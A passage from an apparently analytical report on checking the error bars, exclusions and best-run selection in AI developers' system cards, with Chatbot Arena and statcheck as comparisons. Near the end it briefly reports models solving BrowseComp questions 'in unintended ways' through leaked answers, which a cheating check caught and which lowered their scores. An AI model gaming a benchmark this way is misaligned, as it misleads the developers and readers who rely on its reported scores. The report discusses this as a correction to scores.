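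Dropping the worst runs also narrows the spread between the rest. If a developer makes ten equally good runs and keeps the best five, the average of the five is about 0.74 standard deviations too high, and their standard deviation is only about 0.63 times what it should be. A reader could compare the reported spread with √(W/n), the expected standard deviation between runs, but would need to know W, the within-item variance. The Toolathlon scores provide W and imply a standard deviation of 1.6 points between runs. One narrow spread would prove little, because the standard deviation of five unselected runs is often that low. It would take about ten results with the same pattern to rule out chance (own arithmetic).

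Excluding items changes the denominator. If a model passes 80 of 100 items and the developer drops ten of the failures, the score rises to 88.9%. One run over 100 items can't produce that percentage, and the standard error at that score is 3.3 points with 90 items, compared with 3.1 with 100. Removing a small fraction of the items widens the error bar by only about half that fraction, so recomputing it can't reveal minor exclusions unless the report prints many decimals.

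Exclusions can be legitimate, and the cards disclose several:

- Anthropic left out 34 of 200 program-reconstruction tasks because even the original program scored below 0.9 on the hidden tests. The remaining 166 tasks would make an error bar about 10% wider.
- Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and attributes the omission to limits of its infrastructure. Mythos Preview solved all 35 in every trial, so a Wald bar would have zero width for 35 or 40.
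- Anthropic excluded 16 of 1,251 legal tasks for defects that it had identified before testing. The change in the bar would be about 0.6%.

Failed attempts can affect a score more than excluded items do. On Toolathlon, Anthropic reports 79.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, while the public leaderboard gives 76.2%. In 11 of the leaderboard's 324 attempts, its software produced no record of the model's actions, and the leaderboard counts these attempts as failures. Leaving them out would raise its score to 78.9%, which accounts for about 2.7 of the 3.7 points (own arithmetic). The remaining point is within the noise between runs.

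### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute over selection is about Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the leaderboard for image tasks. Google had ten on the main leaderboard.

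The researchers, many of whom work at the AI company Cohere, tested the effect by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the organisers. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, Arena, the company behind the leaderboard, correctly points out that the intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. Each rating has a 95% half-width of about 21 points, so the 17-point gap is only 1.1 standard errors. But ordinary noise is enough to cause selection bias. With a standard error of about 11 points, the better of two identical copies would on average be rated 6 points too high, and the best of 27 would be rated 22 points too high (own arithmetic).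 The 38-point gap between the two different versions is 2.2 standard errors and more likely reflects a real difference in quality.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated variants with an average rating of 1,200. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. If the ratings are normally distributed, the first figure implies a standard deviation of 65 points and the second one of 27 (own arithmetic), so the two figures cannot come from the same simulation. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, and puts the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation for 50 equally good models with 3,000 votes each gives about 14 points on the usual Elo scale, and ties would lower it (own arithmetic), so luck alone could plausibly produce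 Arena's figure.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as bias. The simulated variants differ in true skill, so part of the gain from selecting the best one reflects real skill. Arena considers that part a benefit, because the test helps a company find its best model. Singh and colleagues object that only some companies knew about the option, which could put a weaker family of models ahead of a stronger one that entered only one model. Arena answers that its policy has been public since March 2024 and is open to every provider. Meta's ratings from private testing are unpublished, so outsiders cannot calculate how much Meta gained.

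Readers could not detect the selection from the rating or its interval, since both are correct for a single model with that many votes. Singh and colleagues therefore want Arena to publish every private result and limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. Arena instead promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes reduce the bias, but they remove it only if the rating excludes the votes used for selection. If a model was selected on 3,000 votes and those still count, 2,000 new votes leave 60% of the original bias (own arithmetic).

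### The best effort setting

Many models let users choose how much effort the model spends on a task, and a developer can publish the score from whichever setting did best. Most scores in the Fable 5.1 card come from the maximum setting. For the coding benchmark FrontierCode, however, Anthropic reports 63.6% for Fable 5.1 at medium effort, where the model's score peaked, compared with 64.9% for Fable 5 at the second-highest setting.

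If the five settings were equally good, the highest score would be, on average, about 1.16 standard deviations too high. FrontierCode has 150 tasks, so single runs at this score can have a standard deviation of at most 3.9 points, and luck could add up to 4.6 points with one run per setting or 2.0 with an average of five (own arithmetic). The actual effect is probably smaller, because Anthropic found a reason in the transcripts for Fable 5.1's peak at medium effort. At higher effort, the model more often changed files outside the task, which the benchmark counts as a failure. Anthropic names both settings and shows the scores at the others, so readers can see the choice.

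## What a mismatch shows and what it does not

When a printed error bar lies outside the recomputed range, the developer's calculation differed from the reader's. The developer may have used a different formula or different data, or mistyped a digit. The reader can use the size of the gap to rule out some causes, but can rarely narrow them to one.

### Reading the size of the gap

The table lists common causes of a mismatch by the ratio of the printed half-width to the 95% half-width that the binomial formula gives for one trial per item. It also lists the information that would confirm or exclude each cause. K is the number of trials per item, and m is the number of items in a group.

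| Printed width ÷ expected width | Common causes | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.5 | The bar shows one standard error, and the reader took it for a 95% interval. | A label, or another result in the report with a known sample size |
| 1/√K (0.71 for two trials, 0.45 for five, 0.32 for ten) | The developer pooled all trials as if they were independent. | The number of trials per item and the formula |
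| Less than 1/√K | The interval covers only the model's attempts at fixed items, or the test gives partial credit. | The scores on each item, and what any bootstrap redraws |
| Between 1/√K and 1 | The developer correctly calculated an item-sampling interval from repeated trials. | The average score on each item |
| Between 1 and √m | The developer allowed for related items. | The size of each group and the number of passes in it |
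| More than 1, with no fixed limit | Results are missing, or the score gives small categories extra weight. | The number of graded results in each category |
| Erratic, with one bar far off while its neighbours fit | Someone copied a number wrongly, or one result comes from a different run. | The raw counts, or a corrected version |

Different causes can produce the same ratio. A bar 1.4 times as wide as expected could come from a test that lost half of its results, or from questions in groups of five with a correlation of 0.25 within each group. Pooled trials seem to explain Anthropic's bars for Terminal-Bench 4.0, but we can infer this only because the card gives both the label and the counts.

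Two causes of a mismatch can also cancel each other out. In Miller's figures for MGSM, the clustered standard error is 1.62 points, while the ordinary 95% half-width would be 1.69 (own arithmetic). A reader who mistook the standard error for a 95% half-width and ignored the clustering across the ten languages would see a close match.

### An unexplained error bar

One error bar in the Fable 5.1 card is much wider than the rest of its table implies. Anthropic reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% (± 0.73%) of harmful requests on the API. That error bar corresponds to about 3,600 to 3,700 independent results, while the other models' bars correspond to 26,000 to 27,200 per thinking setting. With that many results, the API bar would be ± 0.27%, so the reported bar is about 2.7 times as wide as expected (own arithmetic). Fable 5.1's score on claude.ai, 99.53% (± 0.08%), corresponds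 to 24,600 to 32,300 results, which is consistent with the larger count.

Some causes are easy to exclude. The thinking setting can't be responsible, because Fable 5.1 always thinks, both on the API and on claude.ai. The safeguards that block some requests in production can't be responsible either, because Anthropic ran these tests without them. A mistyped score can't explain the mismatch, because even a score of 50%, which gives the widest bar, would have a half-width of only 0.61 points with 26,000 results (own arithmetic).

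Perhaps the API test used fewer requests. The ratio of the two sample sizes is close to seven, and the test covers seven languages, so it may have been run in only one. One language's share of the requests would be 3,714 to 3,886, which gives an error bar of ± 0.71 or ± 0.72. The printed value is ± 0.73, but a loss of 1% to 5% of the answers would explain the difference (own arithmetic, assuming equal numbers per language). Anthropic ran a shortened, English-only version of the test for the Opus 4.1 card, but the caption of the Fable 5.1 table lists all seven languages.

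Alternatively, the bar may account for correlation between results. If every request appears in seven languages, each request forms a group of seven, and grouping can widen the bar by a factor of at most √7, or 2.65. That maximum is again ± 0.71 or ± 0.72, and the bar reaches it only if the model's answer to each request is harmful in all seven languages or in none. With MGSM's correlation of 0.28, the bar would be about ± 0.44. The printed bar for claude.ai is wide enough only for a correlation of less than 0.02 (own arithmetic).

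A developer could instead treat each language as one group and calculate the bar from the spread of the seven language scores. A standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.0 points between languages would give ± 0.73. On claude.ai, chance differences between languages would be enough to produce the printed ± 0.08, so this method could explain both of Fable 5.1's bars (own arithmetic). It does not explain the older models' bars. A standard deviation estimated from seven values is typically off by more than a quarter, so bars calculated this way would not match the binomial formula as closely as those do. For this method to explain Fable 5.1's bars, Anthropic would have had to change its method for the new model alone.

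Treating the 16 policy areas as groups would make the error bar too wide. Anthropic traces most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 to one area, illegal substances. That area alone would raise the half-width to at least about 1.4 points. This figure is our own calculation and assumes that the areas are equally large and that Opus 5's score in this area matches its overall average.

Other interval formulas for a simple proportion do not explain the mismatch either. The Wilson and exact intervals also have a half-width of 0.27 points with 26,000 results, because there are over 1,000 failures. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 twice would give a bar between ± 0.52 and ± 0.54. An equal-weight average over policy areas could be less precise, but the card defines the score as the share of all prompts.

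The 0.73 could be a typing error, though not an obvious one. Changing one digit of 0.27 or swapping its last two digits doesn't give 0.73. Dropping the 2 from 0.273, the half-width for 26,000 results (own arithmetic), would give 0.73, but the other bars in the table have only two decimals.

The child-safety table has a second wide API error bar for the same model, 99.90% (± 0.15%), which implies about 1,900 results, against at least 4,000 on claude.ai. An incomplete set of API results could explain both wide bars, but a typing error in the main table would not explain this one. The number of results seems to vary elsewhere in the child-safety table too. For harmless requests on claude.ai, the bars imply about 2,000 results for Fable 5, 2,300 for Fable 5.1 and 2,600 for Opus 5, although each model has only one thinking setting there (own arithmetic, assuming independent results).

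Still, the child-safety test on the API can't have been in English only. One language would have about 600 requests, so a single harmful answer would make the failure rate at least 0.16%, higher than the printed 0.10%. The error bar may also come from a clustered formula, which groups related requests. If the model gave four harmful answers to about 4,100 requests, three of them to translations of the same request, that formula would give exactly the printed score and half-width (own arithmetic).

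An incomplete set of API results is probably the best explanation, because it doesn't require a new formula for one model, though it leaves the closeness to one seventh as a coincidence. The numbers of requests and harmless responses in each language would settle the question, but the card doesn't report them.

The explanation for the mismatch matters when comparing the models. Fable 5.1 scored 1.67 points below Opus 5 on the API, a gap of 4.4 standard errors with the printed error bars and about 10 with the expected one (own arithmetic). Chance can't easily explain the gap in either case. But if Fable 5.1 answered only some of the requests, part of the gap could come from which ones it answered.

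The card as published on September 1 lists no corrections. Anthropic published a card for Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Mowshowitz reviewed the one for Fable 5.2 in November. These cards usually compare new models with older ones, so either might restate the error bar. A narrower bar there would not prove that the first was a typing error, because Anthropic warns that routine updates to its evaluations change the results of older models. The Opus 5.5 card reports a slightly lower harmless response rate for Opus 5.5 than for Opus 5, again mainly because of illegal substances. This makes it more likely that Fable 5.1's low score reflects a real weakness.

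### How often flags are right elsewhere

Other fields have used checks like this for longer. Statcheck's developers found at least one inconsistent p-value in half of the psychology papers they examined, but critics dispute how many of the program's flags are real errors.

*Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (Schmidt, 2016) describes automatic reports that the statcheck project posted about two of Schmidt's own papers on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. The program flagged 18 results in one paper, four of which were real errors, and 17 in the other, one of which was a real error.

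Schmidt attributes the false alarms mainly to corrected p-values. When data violate a technical assumption of a common test, researchers correct the p-value, usually upward. But they customarily report the original degrees of freedom, from which statcheck calculates a smaller p-value. Statcheck therefore flags papers that make the necessary correction and passes those that wrongly omit it.

The binomial formula can mislead readers of system cards in the same way. If a developer allows for related items, the reported error bar is wider than the formula gives and looks like a mistake, while a bar that ignores the grouping matches the formula.

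Michèle Nuijten, who co-wrote statcheck, apologised to Schmidt for the false alarms and confirmed that the program can't handle corrected p-values. She and her colleagues had acknowledged this limitation in their paper but considered it minor. Only 96 of the 37,717 articles they examined contained "Bonferroni", the name of a common correction, and nine mentioned the correction used in Schmidt's papers. Schmidt doubts these counts, because two of the 49 papers in their validation sample used that rarer correction. If the counts were right, only about one in 10,000 random samples of 49 papers would contain two or more that used it.

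New data published in 2017 covered the program's accuracy on 1,120 tests. By Schmidt's count, 29 of 48 flags were correct, and the program missed an estimated 27 other errors. It did not recognise another 435 tests.

Statcheck did better in a study of another field. Groß (2020), in *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies*, ran it on 114 papers and checked the output by hand. The program flagged 34 of 252 complete test results, 29 of them correctly, and Groß found no errors it had missed among the 252. Three of the five false alarms came from corrections for multiple tests, and the other two from tests it had misclassified. Groß suggests that the problems Schmidt found were less common here because security researchers mostly use simple tests and rarely correct their p-values.

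Language models can now search for a much wider range of errors. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. They reviewed 316 of the possible mistakes it flagged, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263. Most of the mistakes were minor. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them.

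The table compares the four sets of flags. We calculated the intervals for this report, assuming that flags are independent. The intervals are probably too narrow, because flags in the same paper often share a cause.

| Check | Flags reviewed | Correct | Share correct | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| statcheck on Schmidt's two papers | 35 | 5 | 14% | 6% to 29% |
| statcheck, authors' 2017 data as counted by Schmidt | 48 | 29 | 60% | 46% to 73% |
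| statcheck on security studies, by Groß | 34 | 29 | 85% | 70% to 94% |
| GPT-5 checker on AI papers, by Bianchi and colleagues | 316 | 263 | 83% | 79% to 87% |

The first three rows used the same program, so the large differences between them probably come from the papers. A flag is more reliable when the checker's formula suits the statistics used in the field. In system cards, a flag is therefore more reliable for simple pass-or-fail tests with one trial per item than for tests with repeated trials, groups or weighted averages.

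In a more recent critique, *statcheck IS FLAWED BY DESIGN AND NO VALID SPELL CHECKER*, Böschen (2024) tested how well statcheck reads results, using 187 invented ones. Replacing a comma with a semicolon made the program skip a result. In one set of 52 results, each labelled with a different upper-case or lower-case letter, it mistook 43 for chi-squared tests. Böschen concludes that nobody should use statcheck to check the consistency of results. The invented examples show which formats cause errors, but not how often those formats occur in real papers. A person who checks a system card by hand avoids these reading errors but can still make the mistaken assumptions behind Schmidt's false alarms.

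Errors are also common in machine learning papers. Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, examined 49 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. Where a paper reported enough performance measures, they worked backward to the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions and looked for contradictions. They found them in 262 of 2,456 results, across 16 papers. Seven papers, including one of those 16, ran many significance tests without adjusting the threshold. At least one of these two kinds of error appeared in 22 papers, or 45%.

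Shepperd and colleagues did not identify the causes, and they warn that their sample may not represent other areas of machine learning. Their paper contains a small mismatch. The text reports errors in 22 of the 35 papers with enough information, but the table shows errors in 19 of those 35 and in three of the other 14. The total of 22 out of 49 is correct.

### What a flag says about intent

Even a correct flag shows only that a reported number is wrong. Böschen lists several innocent causes, such as miscopying a number, swapping the results of two tests or rounding in the wrong direction. A flag is weaker evidence of intent when honest work often produces the same flag.

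Suppose that developers deliberately misreported 10 of 1,000 published results. Suppose also that half of those 10 produce a mismatch, but that so do 20% of the honest results, because of unlabelled bars, undisclosed trials, related items and typing errors. There would then be 5 mismatches from deliberate misreporting and 198 from honest work. The probability that a given mismatch is deliberate would be 5/203, or 2.5%, compared with 1% before the check. These rates are invented, but the calculation works for any rates:

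odds after the flag = odds before × (mismatch rate of misreported results)/(mismatch rate of honest results).

In the example, the odds rise from 1:99 to 2.5:99. Better disclosure would make a mismatch more informative. If the developers had given all the counts, labels and formulas, and only 2% of honest results still failed the check, about 20% of the mismatches would be deliberate, which is still a minority.

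A mismatch can even be weak evidence of honesty. Deliberate distortion may usually consist of publishing only the best run, which leaves an error bar that is consistent with the sample size. In that case, it might produce a mismatch only 10% of the time, less often than honest results do in the example. A mismatch would then lower the probability of deliberate distortion from 1% to 0.5%.

A flag on a whole document is weaker evidence of dishonesty than a flag on a single result, because a long document has more places for an honest mistake. Half of psychology papers contain inconsistencies, so finding one would only about double the odds of dishonesty, even if every dishonest paper contained one. Bianchi and colleagues' GPT-5 checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of papers, so readers can infer almost nothing about the people who wrote a paper from a flag on it.

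The direction of errors can give some evidence of bias, since honest mistakes should sometimes make a researcher's results look worse. Groß found that in 22 of the 34 flagged results, the printed p-value was more significant than the recalculated one. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 12% of the time (own arithmetic), so this alone is weak evidence of bias. If the Fable 5.1 bar is an error, it goes the other way, because a wide bar makes a result look less precise.

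Several errors in the developer's favour would be more suspicious, but only if they are independent. One wrong spreadsheet formula can distort twenty error bars in the same direction, and those twenty mismatches are then evidence of only one mistake.

### Corrections and false alarms

Supporters of public checks can point to the errors these checks find. Even Schmidt, who objected strongly to the PubPeer reports, confirmed five mistakes in the two papers. AI developers also correct their system cards after publication, sometimes within days.

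One day after releasing the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that came from another model. It also updated an outside organisation's findings to match that organisation's latest report. Two days after releasing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic fixed model names on several figures and corrected the effort level at which the model had done best on one test. OpenAI took nearly three weeks to correct Astra's HealthBench scores.

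Some corrections lower a developer's own headline scores. In March 2026, Anthropic reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, from 74.72% to 74.01%. An improved check for cheating had found nine more problems that the model solved in unintended ways, and Anthropic marked those answers as wrong. Anthropic also marked three of Claude Opus 4.6's answers as wrong for the same reason, which reduced its score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

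A reader can work out the size of the test from these notes. If nine questions make up about 0.71 points, the test must have between 1,250 and 1,286 questions. Of those sizes, only 1,266 fits the old and new scores in both changelogs (own arithmetic, assuming one attempt per question). At a score of 74%, the standard error for 1,266 questions is 1.2 points. The corrections are smaller than that and would barely change the width of an error bar, so a reader could not have found these errors by recomputing the bar.

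One of the corrections itself contains a mismatch of one question. Sonnet 4.6's score with several agents working together fell from 82.62% to 82.07%, a loss of seven questions out of 1,266. According to Anthropic, the improved check flagged 11 solutions, and the agents solved five of those problems again after Anthropic blocked the leaked answers, which accounts for a loss of six. The remaining question is worth 0.08 points and could have many innocent explanations, such as another answer that changed when Anthropic recalculated the score.

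All these corrections concern scores, labels or text. They show that developers are willing to correct a card, but are only indirect evidence of how a developer would respond to a reader who recomputed an error bar.

The main argument against public flags is that false alarms harm people who reported their results properly. Schmidt complains that the statcheck project posted its reports anonymously and without anyone reading the papers. Because PubPeer was known for exposing forged data, researchers could not tell whether a report was a friendly reminder or an accusation. In October 2016, the German Psychological Society demanded that all incorrect entries be deleted. According to Schmidt, even demonstrably wrong entries had still not been corrected in May 2017.

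False alarms could also discourage disclosure, because a report that omits its counts can't fail the check. In Groß's sample, 68 of the 114 papers contained no complete test result, so statcheck could not recalculate any of their results. There is no evidence that the researchers left out the numbers to avoid being flagged, but if flags damage reputations, those researchers risk less than colleagues who report everything.

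Reporting rules can remove that advantage. Groß compared the security papers with papers from a psychology journal that requires full test results, and all of the journal's papers included them. Among papers with full results, the error rates in the two fields were similar. A shared rule requiring system cards to give items, trials and formulas would likewise prevent developers from avoiding scrutiny by reporting less.

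Critics and supporters of automatic checks agree more about their use before publication. Schmidt considers statcheck useful for finding typing errors in a manuscript, and Groß recommends it as an aid to reviewers. When Groß tried this at a workshop in 2019, the reviewers rather than the program found the most serious mistakes. For work that was already public, Shepperd and colleagues planned to contact the researchers concerned, and they ask for civility because anyone can make mistakes. A reader of a system card can likewise send the developer the calculation and its assumptions before publicly flagging a mismatch. For the Fable 5.1 error bar, the reader would only need to ask how many requests the model answered on the API.
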